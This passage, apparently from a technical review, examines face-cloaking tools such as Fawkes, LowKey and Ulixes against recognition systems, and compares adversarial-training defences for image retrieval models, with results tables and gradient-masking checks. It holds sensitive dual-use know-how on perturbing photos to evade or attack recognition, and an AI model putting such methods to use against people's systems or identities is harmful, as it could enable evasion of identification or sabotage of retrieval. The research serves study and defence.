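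|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, first 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes fully protected one co-author in the earlier test but only about a quarter of probes in the later one, and it made almost no difference when an investigator could look through 50 candidates. The groups' different ways of counting a match may partly explain this. According to Shan and colleagues, Rekognition returns a match only above a similarity threshold, so a cloak succeeds by lowering the score below that threshold, which may not be enough in a ranked search. The services may also have changed between the tests, and Cherepanova and colleagues were comparing Fawkes with their own tool.

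LowKey was weaker on full-size photos. In a test with 10 people and 200 probes, Rekognition put the right person first for 11% of probes and in the first 50 for 32.5%, even at the strongest setting. Reducing each person's gallery to five photos cut the top-50 rate to 11%. With more photos, the search is more likely to find one whose perturbation didn't work.

### Weaker transfer in Ulixes

LowKey computes its perturbations on four surrogate models at once. In *Ulixes*, Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how well cloaks made on a single model transfer to others. Their tool alters only the photo submitted for identification, not the gallery. They tested it on two versions of FaceNet, two of VGGFace, and DeepFace, using photo pairs from LFW.

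Ulixes cloaks made on one version of FaceNet reduced the other version's verification accuracy by 76%. Between different families of models, the reduction was 0% to 7%. In the same test, Fawkes caused reductions of 2% to 3%, and Face-Off, another cloaking tool, 3% to 6%. For Ulixes, combining several surrogate models, excluding the one under test, raised the reduction to between 22% and 55%. The 55% was for a FaceNet target, and the surrogates may have included the other version of FaceNet.

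The largest figure, a 76% fall in accuracy, is hard to explain unless it mainly describes the matching pairs. Half of the LFW pairs show two different people, so a system that rejected every pair would still be right half the time. The two FaceNet targets also have identical results for every attack, so they may not be separate measurements. The low figures between model families still suggest that a cloak made on one model may not work against models from other families.

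On Face++, Ulixes reduced identification accuracy from 96% to 45%, and Fawkes reduced it to 90%. Shan and colleagues had reported that Fawkes gave full protection on the same service, but they altered the gallery photos, which is how Fawkes is meant to be used.

### The trainer who waits

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied an operator who knows nothing about the cloaking tool and switches to a newer model. They used FaceScrub photos, treating 70% as posted photos and 30% as clean test photos. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's posted photos at the tool's strongest setting and none of the other 529 celebrities' photos. The system gave each test photo the name attached to the nearest posted photo. They repeated this for 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates, which are the same as protection rates.

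They tested the original Fawkes (version 0.3), its update (version 1.0) and LowKey on seven embedding models. Five were the established face models FaceNet, WebFace, VGG-Face, Celeb1M and ArcFace. The other two were MagFace, a face model from March 2021, and CLIP, an image-text model from January 2021 that they adapted to faces.

| Tool and release date | Its own surrogate | Other established models | MagFace | Adapted CLIP |
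|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3, July 2020 | Protects | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fawkes 1.0, April 2021 | Protects (100%) | Protects | Fails | Fails |
| LowKey, January 2021 | Not tested | Protects | Protects | Mostly fails (16%) |

The adapted CLIP misidentified about 8% of clean photos, so LowKey added only about 8 percentage points of error. For one celebrity in ftramer's *FaceCure*, the study's code page, the protection rate on MagFace was 0% with Fawkes and 100% with LowKey.

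Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that protection declines as better models appear. The release dates support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. Fawkes 0.3 also failed on models older than the tool, and Fawkes 1.0 came out after both models that defeated it. LowKey still worked on MagFace, a newer model. The best example of a later model defeating a cloak is the adapted CLIP, although the original CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey.

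A later model's architecture and training data may matter more than its age. MagFace and LowKey's surrogates are convolutional networks trained on the same collection of celebrity photos, MS-Celeb-1M, while CLIP is a transformer that learned from images and captions. CLIP's resistance to the cloaks also depended on how it was adapted to faces. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of that resistance. Averaging the weights, with 60% from the fine-tuned model and 40% from the original, restored it. If the researchers chose that mixture because it resisted LowKey, the operator they simulated knew more than one who simply waits for newer models.

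A separate experiment on ordinary image classification covers a longer period. The researchers perturbed photos against four networks available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tested the photos on later networks. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of them correctly, compared with 76% of clean photos. The best network from 2018 reached 49%, and a vision transformer from October 2020 reached 57%, compared with 83% on clean photos. Later networks generally did better, but that 2018 network beat five of the six that followed it. The perturbations still lowered the 2020 transformer's accuracy by 26 percentage points, a larger drop than the paper's description of the attack as "near-ineffective" suggests.

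### The trainer who uses the tool

An operator who knows about a cloaking tool can train a model against it instead of waiting for a later one, because anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey on public photos to get matching pairs of clean and cloaked images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for 265 FaceScrub celebrities. They fine-tuned the WebFace model to give both versions of a photo the same identity, removed the classification layer, and tested the model on people whose cloaked photos it had not seen.

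Before this training, WebFace misidentified 55% to 77% of the clean photos of people who had used one of the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* (ICLR Blogposts) reports error rates of 5% to 8% after it, with or without cloaks. The model also resisted the tools on a second set of celebrity photos not used in the training.

This is easier than general adversarial training because the operator only has to resist perturbations that are already fixed. In general adversarial training, the attacker can compute new ones against the hardened model.

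Shan and colleagues had tested a different countermeasure, in which a company hardens its model without using cloaked photos. When the company's model was much more hardened than the user's surrogate, protection fell to 64%. A more visible perturbation restored protection to 100%, but a user would have to choose it before knowing which model the company will use.

The operator can also detect and discard cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos also detected LowKey photos, but one trained only on LowKey photos missed more than half of the Fawkes photos. Discarding cloaked photos helps the operator only if clean photos of the same person remain.

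### Why the order of moves matters

All these strategies rely on the operator acting after the user. Once someone has copied a photo, its owner can't change the perturbation in that copy, but the operator can run any new model on it. The cloak therefore has to defeat every model that anyone tries. If it had an 80% chance of defeating each new model, independently, its chance of defeating five in a row would be about 33%.

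Better tools don't restore the protection of photos already copied. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a user's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with Fawkes 1.0. Fawkes 1.0 gave perfect protection against the Celeb1M model when used for all the photos, but the error rate with the mixture was only 6%, because the search needs just one recognisable gallery photo and the older cloaks hardly affected that model. Posting a single unaltered photo weakens protection for the same reason. The operator could also use only photos taken before the first cloaking tools existed, since a face changes slowly enough for a photo taken at 20 to identify someone at 30.

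The order is reversed when people change their appearance in front of a camera, for example with a printed patch, because the system is already in place and they can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also suggest that a cloaking tool could make secret random choices for each user, so that training on one person's cloaks wouldn't help against another's. They describe this as an open problem, and such randomness wouldn't stop an operator who waits for a better model.

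### The case for cloaking anyway

Shan and colleagues called Fawkes a first step and never claimed it was future-proof. They expected cloaking to improve along with face recognition. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's developers, told UChicago CS that he expected short-term countermeasures but a lasting role for such tools. The argument from the order of moves is a strong objection to that hope for old photos, because improving the tool doesn't change photos that are already cloaked.

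A more modest defence of cloaking is that it can help for a while. An ICLR Blogposts article supports new laws, as do Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, but argues that legislation is slow and a technical stopgap would be useful in the meantime. LowKey's results on Rekognition and Azure are evidence that a cloak can work against systems in use at the time. Temporary protection may be enough for someone worried about a particular search this year, but not for someone who wants to stay unidentifiable for a decade. Cloaking could also backfire if it persuades people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

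Cloaking might also make recognition require more computation, but the available evidence suggests that the increase is small. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a resistant model, which the system used only when MagFace found no close match. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean photos, and fewer than 2% of those photos needed both models. A bigger obstacle is that an operator who has kept only the embeddings would have to collect the photos again before switching models.

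### Re-tests since 2021

Croft and colleagues included LowKey in their 2025 experiments on face detectors, but the recognition network was ArcFace, which is older than LowKey. Their results therefore concern image preparation, not newer models. The face attacks published between 2024 and 2026, such as Adv-TGD and diverse parameters augmentation, were also tested only on models that already existed, including FaceNet, from 2015.

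According to DIYPhotography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (2026), Fawkes is still available but becoming dated, though that is a reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement. In their 2026 survey of 112 ways to hide identity in face images, Wei and colleagues describe methods that alter finished digital photos as the most vulnerable to re-identification. They also call for standard benchmarks, because researchers currently evaluate protection in different ways.

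A benchmark for cloaking could save each tool's output when the tool is released and test the same files against new models every year. It would also need to test them against models from before the release, including some unrelated to the tool's surrogates, to show whether a cloak has lost its effect or never transferred well.

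## Adversarial training of embedding models

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at every step and trains it on the perturbed images, so the perturbations change as the model does.

Most adversarial training methods for embedding models raise R@1 from near zero to between 10% and 55% against an attacker with full access to the model. Nearly all of them also lower R@1 on clean images, by 1 to 45 points. They differ mainly in how they keep the training attacks strong without making the model collapse.

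### Why triplets complicate adversarial training

For a classifier with parameters θ, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

The inner part is an attack on one image, which projected gradient descent can approximate. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked image. The label y_i never changes, so each image's target does not depend on the other images in the batch.

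The triplet loss for an image depends on the positive and negative images paired with it, whose embeddings change as the network trains. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, warns that this lack of a fixed target can keep training from converging.

Panum, Wang and colleagues point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) that the developer also has to decide how to sample the triplets and which member of each to perturb. Their batches hold 112 images, two from each class, which gives 12,320 possible triplets (112 anchors, each with one positive and 110 negatives). The most damaging perturbation of an image may differ from one triplet to the next.

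Strong attacks can also cause embedding collapse. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and an attack moves the positive to a distance of 1.2 from the anchor and the negative to a distance of 0.5. The triplet loss is then 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. A network that gives every image the same embedding has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet, whatever the perturbation. If the average loss under attack stays above 0.2, the network can lower it by collapsing, but it then can't retrieve anything.

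When Zhou and colleagues applied the adversarial training method used for classifiers directly to ranking models in 2020, the training loss diverged, which they attributed to overly strong perturbations. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, identify two main limitations of later defences, which are that training can still collapse and that the training attacks are too weak. These are hard to fix together because the easiest way to prevent collapse is to weaken the attack.

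### Perturbing one member of each triplet

Panum and colleagues write down three versions of the training problem. One perturbs the whole training set at once, which is too expensive and doesn't fit training in batches. Another perturbs a single member of each pair or triplet. If that member is the positive p, with a for the anchor, n for the negative and α for the margin, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{mean}_{(a,p,n)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big[d(a,p+\delta)-d(a,n)+\alpha\big]_+$$

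where d is the distance between the embeddings of two images. The remaining version keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty, λ max d(x+δ, x), on how far a perturbation can move each image.

In their experiments, Panum and colleagues perturbed the positive but not the negatives, because a negative that lands very close to the anchor can destabilise training. To save time, they computed each training perturbation in one gradient step from a random start. They used ResNet-50 models initialised with ImageNet weights.

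The experiments used photos of 200 bird species (CUB), 196 car models (CARS196) and eBay products (Stanford Online Products, or SOP), with half of the classes for training and the other half for testing. The test attack took five steps with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The table gives R@1 in percent.

| Dataset and loss | Clean, ordinary | Clean, hardened | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, hardened |
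|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, contrastive | 59.1 | 58.2 | 3.9 | 20.3 |
| Birds, triplet | 59.3 | 53.4 | 4.0 | 16.9 |
| Cars, contrastive | 74.0 | 72.1 | 1.4 | 35.7 |
| Cars, triplet | 74.0 | 71.9 | 0.7 | 36.2 |
| Products, contrastive | 71.8 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| Products, triplet | 69.6 | 64.0 | 0.2 | 39.3 |

The hardened models lost between 0.9 and 5.9 points of clean R@1, a smaller loss than with most later methods. The small perturbation budget is probably part of the reason, since later work usually trains and tests at 8/255. The test attack was also fairly mild, as it pushed each image away from its nearest match in five steps without pulling it towards a wrong image. A longer attack on the ranking might have left lower scores.

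Panum and colleagues also tested VisualPhishNet, an earlier system that detects fake websites by comparing screenshots. Its developers had trained it to resist attacks, but its R@1 fell from 64.0% to 42.8% under attack. Panum and colleagues concluded that it was less robust than its developers had reported. Their own contrastive model reached 56.7% under the same attack.

### Embedding shifts and the anti-collapse triplet

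Zhou and colleagues built their 2020 defence on the fact that every ranking attack has to move an embedding some distance. Their embedding-shifted triplet (EST) replaces each image x in the triplet with the version whose embedding lies as far as possible from the original:

$$L_{\text{EST}}=L_{\text{triplet}}(\hat q,\hat p,\hat n),\qquad \hat x=x+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d(x+\delta,\,x)$$

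This training converges, but Zhou and colleagues found in their 2021 extension that it does so slowly and greatly reduces clean accuracy. They attribute both problems to the uncontrolled direction of the shifts. Suppose the query lies at 0 degrees in a plane, its match at 20 and a negative at 60. If the attack turns the query to 90 degrees and barely moves the negative, the loss pushes the negative away from 90 degrees and so towards the clean query and its match. A shift can also turn a difficult triplet into an easy one with zero loss, so the network learns nothing from it.

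Zhou and colleagues tested simple fixes. One perturbs only the positive and the negative and leaves the query clean, which gives the loss a stable reference point. Another trains on the clean triplet and penalizes the largest possible shift in each image's embedding, much like the penalty used by Panum and colleagues.

With the penalty, perturbations with a budget of 77/255 moved Fashion-MNIST embeddings by an average distance of only 0.022, compared with 1.531 without a defence. Yet an attacker who pulled a query towards a random other image reached an average cosine similarity of 0.964. Such a small shift can't create that similarity, so unrelated images must already have had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The penalty had apparently squeezed all the embeddings into a small region, a partial collapse, though R@1 on clean images was still 71.2%, down from 87.6%. A small shift is therefore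 evidence of robustness only if it is small compared with the usual distance between different images.

The anti-collapse triplet (ACT) chooses the direction of the attack. It perturbs the positive and the negative so that their embeddings move towards each other, then trains the network to separate them:

$$(\hat p,\hat n)=\arg\min_{\delta_p,\,\delta_n}\ \|f(p+\delta_p)-f(n+\delta_n)\|,\qquad L_{\text{ACT}}=L_{\text{triplet}}(q,\hat p,\hat n)$$

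where f is the network. If the attack succeeds completely, the two embeddings coincide, their distances to the query are equal, and the loss equals the margin. A collapsed network has the same loss, so collapsing offers no improvement over even the most successful attack.

Zhou and colleagues compared the defences on ResNet-18 models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. Each cell gives clean R@1, then R@1 after an attack that maximises the query's shift, then an overall robustness score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The score averages ten results from attacks with full access to the model.

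| Defence | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 0.0 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 0.0 / 4.0 |
| EST | 8.5 / 1.4 / 5.3 | 30.7 / 2.9 / 7.3 | 46.0 / 9.6 / 31.7 |
| EST with a clean query | 13.6 / 7.0 / 26.6 | 31.9 / 7.1 / 26.1 | 47.2 / 18.3 / 47.2 |
| ACT | 27.5 / 11.1 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 16.3 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 21.2 / 50.8 |

ACT beats EST on every measure in the table, but it still lowers clean R@1 by 26 points on the birds, 19 on the cars and 15 on the products. EST lowers it by 45, 32 and 17 points. The EST model's robustness hardly matters on the bird photos, because even without an attack it finds the right species in only about one of every twelve searches.

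The gain in robustness also depends on the attack. One of the ten attacks moves each query towards the nearest wrong image. On the birds, ACT raised R@1 under this attack only from 14.1% to 14.9%, although the undefended model fell from a much higher clean accuracy. On the products, ACT raised R@1 under the same attack from 6.3% to 27.8%.

Some of ACT's advantage over EST may come from the training settings. On Fashion-MNIST, raising the triplet loss margin from 0.2 to 0.8 increased EST's robustness score from 36.4 to 63.9, close to ACT's 67.7, and lowered its clean R@1 by only 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues did not report the effect of this change on the bird, car or product datasets.

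### Setting the difficulty of each triplet

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, adjust the strength of the attack directly. They define the hardness of a triplet, which is the loss before the margin and the floor at zero:

$$H=d(q,p)-d(q,n)$$

The developer picks a target hardness, and the attack perturbs the triplet only until it reaches that target.

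Suppose a query lies 0.35 from its match and 1.00 from a negative. Its hardness is −0.65, and with a margin of 0.2 its loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from it. Another clean triplet in the batch has distances of 0.80 and 0.90, a hardness of −0.10 and a loss of 0.10. The developer can use this second triplet as the target and perturb the first until its distances are, for example, 0.65 and 0.75, which also gives a loss of 0.10. An attack at full strength might instead reach distances of 1.10 and 0.50, for a loss of 0.80. A collapsed network has a loss of only 0.2, so a batch full of such triplets would favour collapse.

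With a target of −0.65, the attack would not change the images and training would be ordinary. With a target that no perturbation can reach, the attack would run at full strength, as in a classifier's adversarial training. Zhou and Patel use formulas that raise the target gradually during training, so the network trains on hard triplets only after it has learned to handle easier ones. They also add a loss term on the arrangement of clean and perturbed images within each class. They report that the complete method beats earlier defences on robustness, training speed and clean accuracy.

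Tian and colleagues object that limiting the attack also limits how robust the model can become. Their method, CA-TRIDE, has a component for each of the two limitations they identify. To make the attack stronger, it perturbs the anchor separately from the positive and the negative. A plausible reason this helps is that when all three images move together, each needs to cover only part of the distance, so the network trains on smaller shifts than an attacker who can perturb only one image would have to produce.

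To prevent collapse, CA-TRIDE measures how close the model is to collapsing, which Tian and colleagues call collapseness, and uses this measure when optimising the perturbation. The training attack therefore adapts to the state of the model instead of following a fixed target. Tian and colleagues also identify two drawbacks of the existing robustness score and propose another. They report that CA-TRIDE outperforms earlier defences on three datasets by both scores.

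Kira and colleagues, who developed the rank attack on place recognition models, put the loss in R@1 on clean images from these defences at about 15 to 26 points on the bird and product datasets. This range matches ACT's losses of 15.4 and 26.4 points but understates EST's loss on the bird dataset. It also doesn't cover the models by Panum and colleagues, which lost at most 5.9 points at a perturbation budget about a third as large.

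### Several models that share their attacks

Users may also group images without stored reference images. An attacker can then perturb both images in a comparison, whereas in a search the gallery embeddings usually stay fixed. Ke argues that defences that need labelled reference images to generate attacks during training don't fit this case.

Ke's ensemble adversarial training uses several models. The developer splits the training set into as many parts as there are models, and each model trains on all the parts except one. The training perturbations come from the sum of all the models' gradients, so each model practises against images that disturb the whole group. Its loss is

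$$L=\beta L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)L_{\text{attacked}}$$

where β sets the balance between clean and perturbed images. In use, each model predicts a label and the most common one wins.

Ke trained small MobileNetV2 networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested them against ten-step attacks at 8/255. The table gives R@1 in percent, first on clean images and then under attack. The third dataset, In-Shop, is a collection of clothing photos.

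| Dataset | No defence | One model, adversarial training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 53.3 / 7.2 | 53.2 / 18.0 | 52.8 / 24.0 |
| Cars | 51.4 / 5.5 | 40.0 / 14.2 | 54.7 / 22.8 |
| Clothes | 61.0 / 16.3 | 57.3 / 38.1 | 58.7 / 43.2 |

The ensemble loses at most 2.3 points of clean R@1 and gains 3.3 on the cars. Part of its advantage comes from running several models, which increases the computation needed for every search. But three models that Ke trained separately and combined by voting reached only 17.9% on the birds under attack, the same as one adversarially trained model. Sharing the attacks raised the score to 21.5%, and splitting the training data raised it to 24.0%.

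Ke chose voting over averaging because an attacker can't compute a gradient through a vote. This protection is weak, since an attacker can still use the gradients of the individual models. Ke also tested the models individually, and each was more robust than the competing defences, so the vote doesn't account for the whole result.

Two other methods from classification did less well. Mix-up, which trains on blends of two images, raised the score under attack on the bird images only from 7.2% to 8.8%. TRADES, which balances a clean loss against a penalty for changes in the model's output under attack, raised clean R@1 on the bird images to 55.9%, but R@1 under attack was only 10.8%.

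### Pedestrians and binary codes

Developers could adversarially train a person re-identification model against attacks on its classification loss, which has fixed labels, but a real attacker will target distances between embeddings. Bai et al. and Bouniot et al. therefore proposed adversarial training against distance attacks. According to Ke, Bai et al.'s method needs labelled reference images to produce its training perturbations. Re-identification datasets contain such images, because each person appears in several labelled photos.

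Hashing models round each network output to +1 or −1, and a defence can use this step. If the network outputs 0.9 for one bit and 0.05 for another, both round to +1, but a perturbation that lowers each output by 0.1 flips only the second bit. Adversarial training can therefore concentrate on keeping the outputs for perturbed images away from zero. If the training images have labels, the developer can also assign one representative code to each label and train the network to map perturbed images towards that code, which provides the fixed target that triplets lack.

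### Anchoring a model to its own earlier version

The defences for triplets mostly train small networks, from scratch or from ImageNet weights. A developer who already has an accurate model would prefer to make it robust while preserving its accuracy. One way is to use the original model's embeddings as fixed targets. FARE, a method for CLIP image encoders, fine-tunes the encoder so that a perturbed image's embedding stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. This needs no labels or triplets, and it discourages collapse because the targets are already spread out.

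Adversarially trained CLIP encoders also make image retrieval more robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that similarity models built on these encoders kept a much higher mAP under attack than ordinary CLIP, which fell close to zero, and lost only a little mAP on clean images.

Kira and colleagues combine the anchor with a ranking loss in a method they call anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning, or ARAFT. They start from the released weights of SuperVLAD and BoQ, the two place recognition models built on DINOv2 that lost practically all their R@1 at a budget of 1/255. One training step works as follows:

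1. Take a batch of 20 places with four street photos each, and use one photo of each place as the query.
2. Find the query's hardest positive, which is the photo of the same place with the most distant embedding, and the five nearest photos of other places.
3. Attack the query for five steps to move the hardest positive behind those wrong photos.
4. Compute the loss, which has three terms, and update all the network's parameters.

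With x for the clean query, x′ for the attacked one, f_θ for the model in training and f₀ for the frozen original, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}+\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\|^2$$

L_clean is the loss that the models' original developers used, applied to clean images. The last term is the anchor. The ranking term starts from the soft rank r̃ of the hardest positive, a smooth version of its position in the list, and with τ = 0.05 it is

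$$L_{\text{rank}}=4\tau^2\ln\!\left(1+e^{(\tilde r-1.5)/\tau}\right)$$

If the positive ranks first by a clear margin, r̃ is 1 and the loss is nearly zero. If one wrong photo ranks ahead of it, r̃ is 2 and the loss is 0.1. If all five wrong photos do, r̃ is 6 and the loss is 0.9.

A search counts as correct if any photo of the right place comes first, so defending the closest positive would be enough. Using the hardest positive instead keeps more queries contributing to training, because the loss on the closest positive falls to zero once one positive is safe.

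Kira and colleagues also introduce the attack gradually, training for one pass through the data without attacks and then raising the budget from 0.4/255 to 4/255 over five passes. To detect collapse, they compare the ten nearest neighbours of 256 images under the new model and the frozen one, and stop training if the average overlap falls below 15%.

### Choosing a checkpoint within a clean-accuracy budget

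Robustness and clean accuracy both change during adversarial training, so the choice of when to stop can determine how well a method appears to perform. Kira and colleagues fixed a rule in advance. Every three passes, they measured clean R@1 on 2,000 validation queries, and R@1 under a ten-step attack at 2/255 and at 4/255, then averaged the two attacked results to get a robust score. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest robust score among those that had lost no more than five points of clean R@1.

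Under this rule, ARAFT raised the robust score from zero to 47.3 on SuperVLAD and 55.3 on BoQ, and lowered the clean score by 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain adversarial training used the same attack and schedule, but with no anchor and a hinge ranking loss. It had no usable checkpoint on either model, and after three passes its clean score had already fallen by 9.5 and 6.9 points. Its robust score later overtook ARAFT's, when its clean score had fallen by 14.3 and 13.0 points, and peaked at 56.1 and 58.3.

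The five-point limit applied only to the validation photos, which come from Copenhagen and San Francisco. The table gives average R@1 (%) on four other test sets, using each method's most robust checkpoint and a 100-step attack.

| Model | Training | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
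| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

On these test sets, ARAFT lowered scores by 12 to 14 points on average, nearly three times the drop on validation data. The drop was only 1.6 to 2.5 points on Pitts30k, a set of city photos, but 17 to 24 points on SPED and Nordland, where seasons and lighting change between query and gallery. Some of this drop comes from fine-tuning itself, since a copy of SuperVLAD that Kira and colleagues trained the same way without attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland.

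ARAFT does better than plain adversarial training only on clean images and under weaker attacks. At 8/255, twice the training budget, ARAFT kept an R@1 of at most 6.4% on any test set, while plain adversarial training kept up to 31.0%. Plain adversarial training is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects strong attacks and can accept losing ten more points on clean images.

Kira and colleagues tested the method on SuperVLAD with parts removed or replaced. Without the anchor, no checkpoint stayed within five points of the original clean accuracy, and the most robust one lost 11.1 points. The anchor, which is borrowed from FARE, therefore seems to provide most of the benefit on clean accuracy. Protecting the closest positive instead of the hardest lowered the robust score by 5.2 points. With the closest positive, a simple hinge gave the same score as the smooth ranking loss,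 42.1, but they did not train a hinge version with the hardest positive.

The developer also has to retrain the whole network. In short trial runs, freezing four or eight of DINOv2's blocks gave a robust score of at most 0.15, compared with 35.4 when all blocks were trained.

A hardened model can appear robust merely because its gradients have become useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. To check for this, Kira and colleagues increased the attack on SuperVLAD from 100 to 500 steps on one test set, which did not change R@1. They also raised the perturbation budget to about 32/255, which reduced R@1 to zero, as expected if the attack is working. They did not test the hardened models with gradient-free attacks or with perturbations made on another model.

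## How well hardened models resist transferred attacks

Researchers have tested hardened embedding models almost entirely with attacks that have full access to the model. Like Kira and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues ran no transferred attacks on the models they hardened with the anti-collapse triplet (ACT), and they leave open whether perturbations still transfer to a ranking model with a strong defence. The closest thing to a direct test comes from face cloaking, where Fawkes still protected the user 64% of the time when Shan and colleagues hardened a company's model much more than the user's surrogate.

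White-box results can fill part of this gap because they put an upper limit on the damage a transferred attack can do, but only if the white-box attack was strong.

### Why a transferred attack should be weaker

Write L_T for the loss that the attacker wants to raise on the target model, and δ_S for a perturbation computed on a surrogate within the budget ε. Then

$$L_T(x+\delta_S)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_T(x+\delta)$$

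The right-hand side is the most damage any perturbation of that size can do. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradient to search for this maximum, while a transferred attack gets close to it only if the source and target models respond to similar patterns. If no perturbation within the budget can push R@1 below 40%, no transferred one can either.

Projected gradient descent may stop well short of the maximum, however. If a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack makes no progress. The model then scores as well under a white-box attack as on clean images, an effect called gradient masking. An attacker with a copy of the network that lacks the rounding step gets a useful gradient, and might raise a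 value from 100 to 108. Rounding turns 100 into 96 and 108 into 112, so the target network receives twice the change the attacker made. The rounding in hashing models can also cause gradient masking.

If a transferred perturbation does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box test has missed a stronger attack. A small gap may only reflect an unlucky optimiser run. In the landmark-retrieval experiments by Li and colleagues, a perturbation made on a related model did 5 points more damage than one made on the target, although neither model had any defence. A fair comparison also requires both attacks to have the same budget and goal, since a white-box attack that only pushes the embedding away can reduce R@1 less than a transferred attack on the ranking.

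### Checks on the white-box attack

The simplest check is to use a stronger optimiser. Kira and colleagues used an attack that halves its step size for a query when the score stops improving, then continues from the best point found. With 100 steps at 4/255, this attack gave an R@1 within 0.4 points of that from a plain 20-step attack on all four test sets. Random restarts help when an attack gets stuck near its starting point, so on one test set they also tried three runs, the later ones from random starting points. R@1 did not change.

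Defences trained on weak attacks can fail against attacks with more steps. Zhou and colleagues retrained their older defence, the embedding-shifted triplet (EST), with one-step perturbations. Its R@1 was 47.7% on the clean bird photos, but a 32-step attack on the embedding reduced this to zero.

Raising the perturbation budget also tests the attack's optimiser. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, and if the measured damage falls, the optimiser has failed. Zhou and colleagues saw this on an undefended model for car photos, using an attack that pushes one chosen result down the list while keeping others near the top. It moved the chosen result to an average rank of 10.0% of the gallery at 2/255 but only 3.8% at 8/255. They explain that the larger budget triggers the penalty for disturbing the other results, which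 then dominates the loss. Kira and colleagues found no case in which R@1 under attack rose with the budget.

The other check is to keep raising the perturbation budget until the model fails. At 128/255 an attacker can turn any photo uniformly grey, so no model can find the right match, and if one seems to, that is evidence that the attack is broken. Kira and colleagues' method, ARAFT, passed this check. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 77/255 on Fashion-MNIST, their training budget for that dataset, so they did not test a budget at which every model must fail.

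Gradient masking does not affect attacks that use no gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs, was no more effective than white-box attacks against the paper's hardened encoders. More iterations made little difference, and a large enough perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero.

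Processing images in batches can also make a test unreliable. SuperVLAD's last layer compares all the images in a batch, so one photo's embedding depends on the others processed with it. An attack computed in batches would succeed or fail for the batch as a whole, so Kira and colleagues processed each test image separately.

The masking checks covered only SuperVLAD, so the evidence that BoQ, the other hardened model, is robust comes only from the two main attacks. A useful transfer test for both models would craft perturbations on the released original weights, which anyone can download. These are probably the best surrogates an outsider could find, because the hardened models began as copies of them and the anchor term kept the embeddings close to the originals.

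### What the white-box figures imply

If the white-box attacks are nearly as strong as possible, R@1 under a transferred attack of the same size should fall between the white-box and clean results. The next table gives this range for ACT at 8/255 and ARAFT at 4/255. For ACT, the lower end is the lowest R@1 under three of the white-box attacks. The last column gives the share of its clean R@1 that the undefended model would have to lose to fall below the hardened model's clean R@1.

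| Model | Undefended, clean | Hardened, clean | Hardened, white-box | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, birds | 53.9% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 49% |
| ACT, cars | 62.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 31% |
| ACT, products | 62.9% | 47.5% | 21.2% | 24% |
| ARAFT, SuperVLAD | 84.2% | 71.9% | 22.8% | 15% |
| ARAFT, BoQ | 87.9% | 74.3% | 26.0% | 15% |

The lower ends of the ranges are approximate, because different attacks succeed on different queries, and an attacker who chose the best one for each query would do more damage. The ranges are also wide. For SuperVLAD, R@1 under a transferred attack could be anywhere from 23% to 72%.

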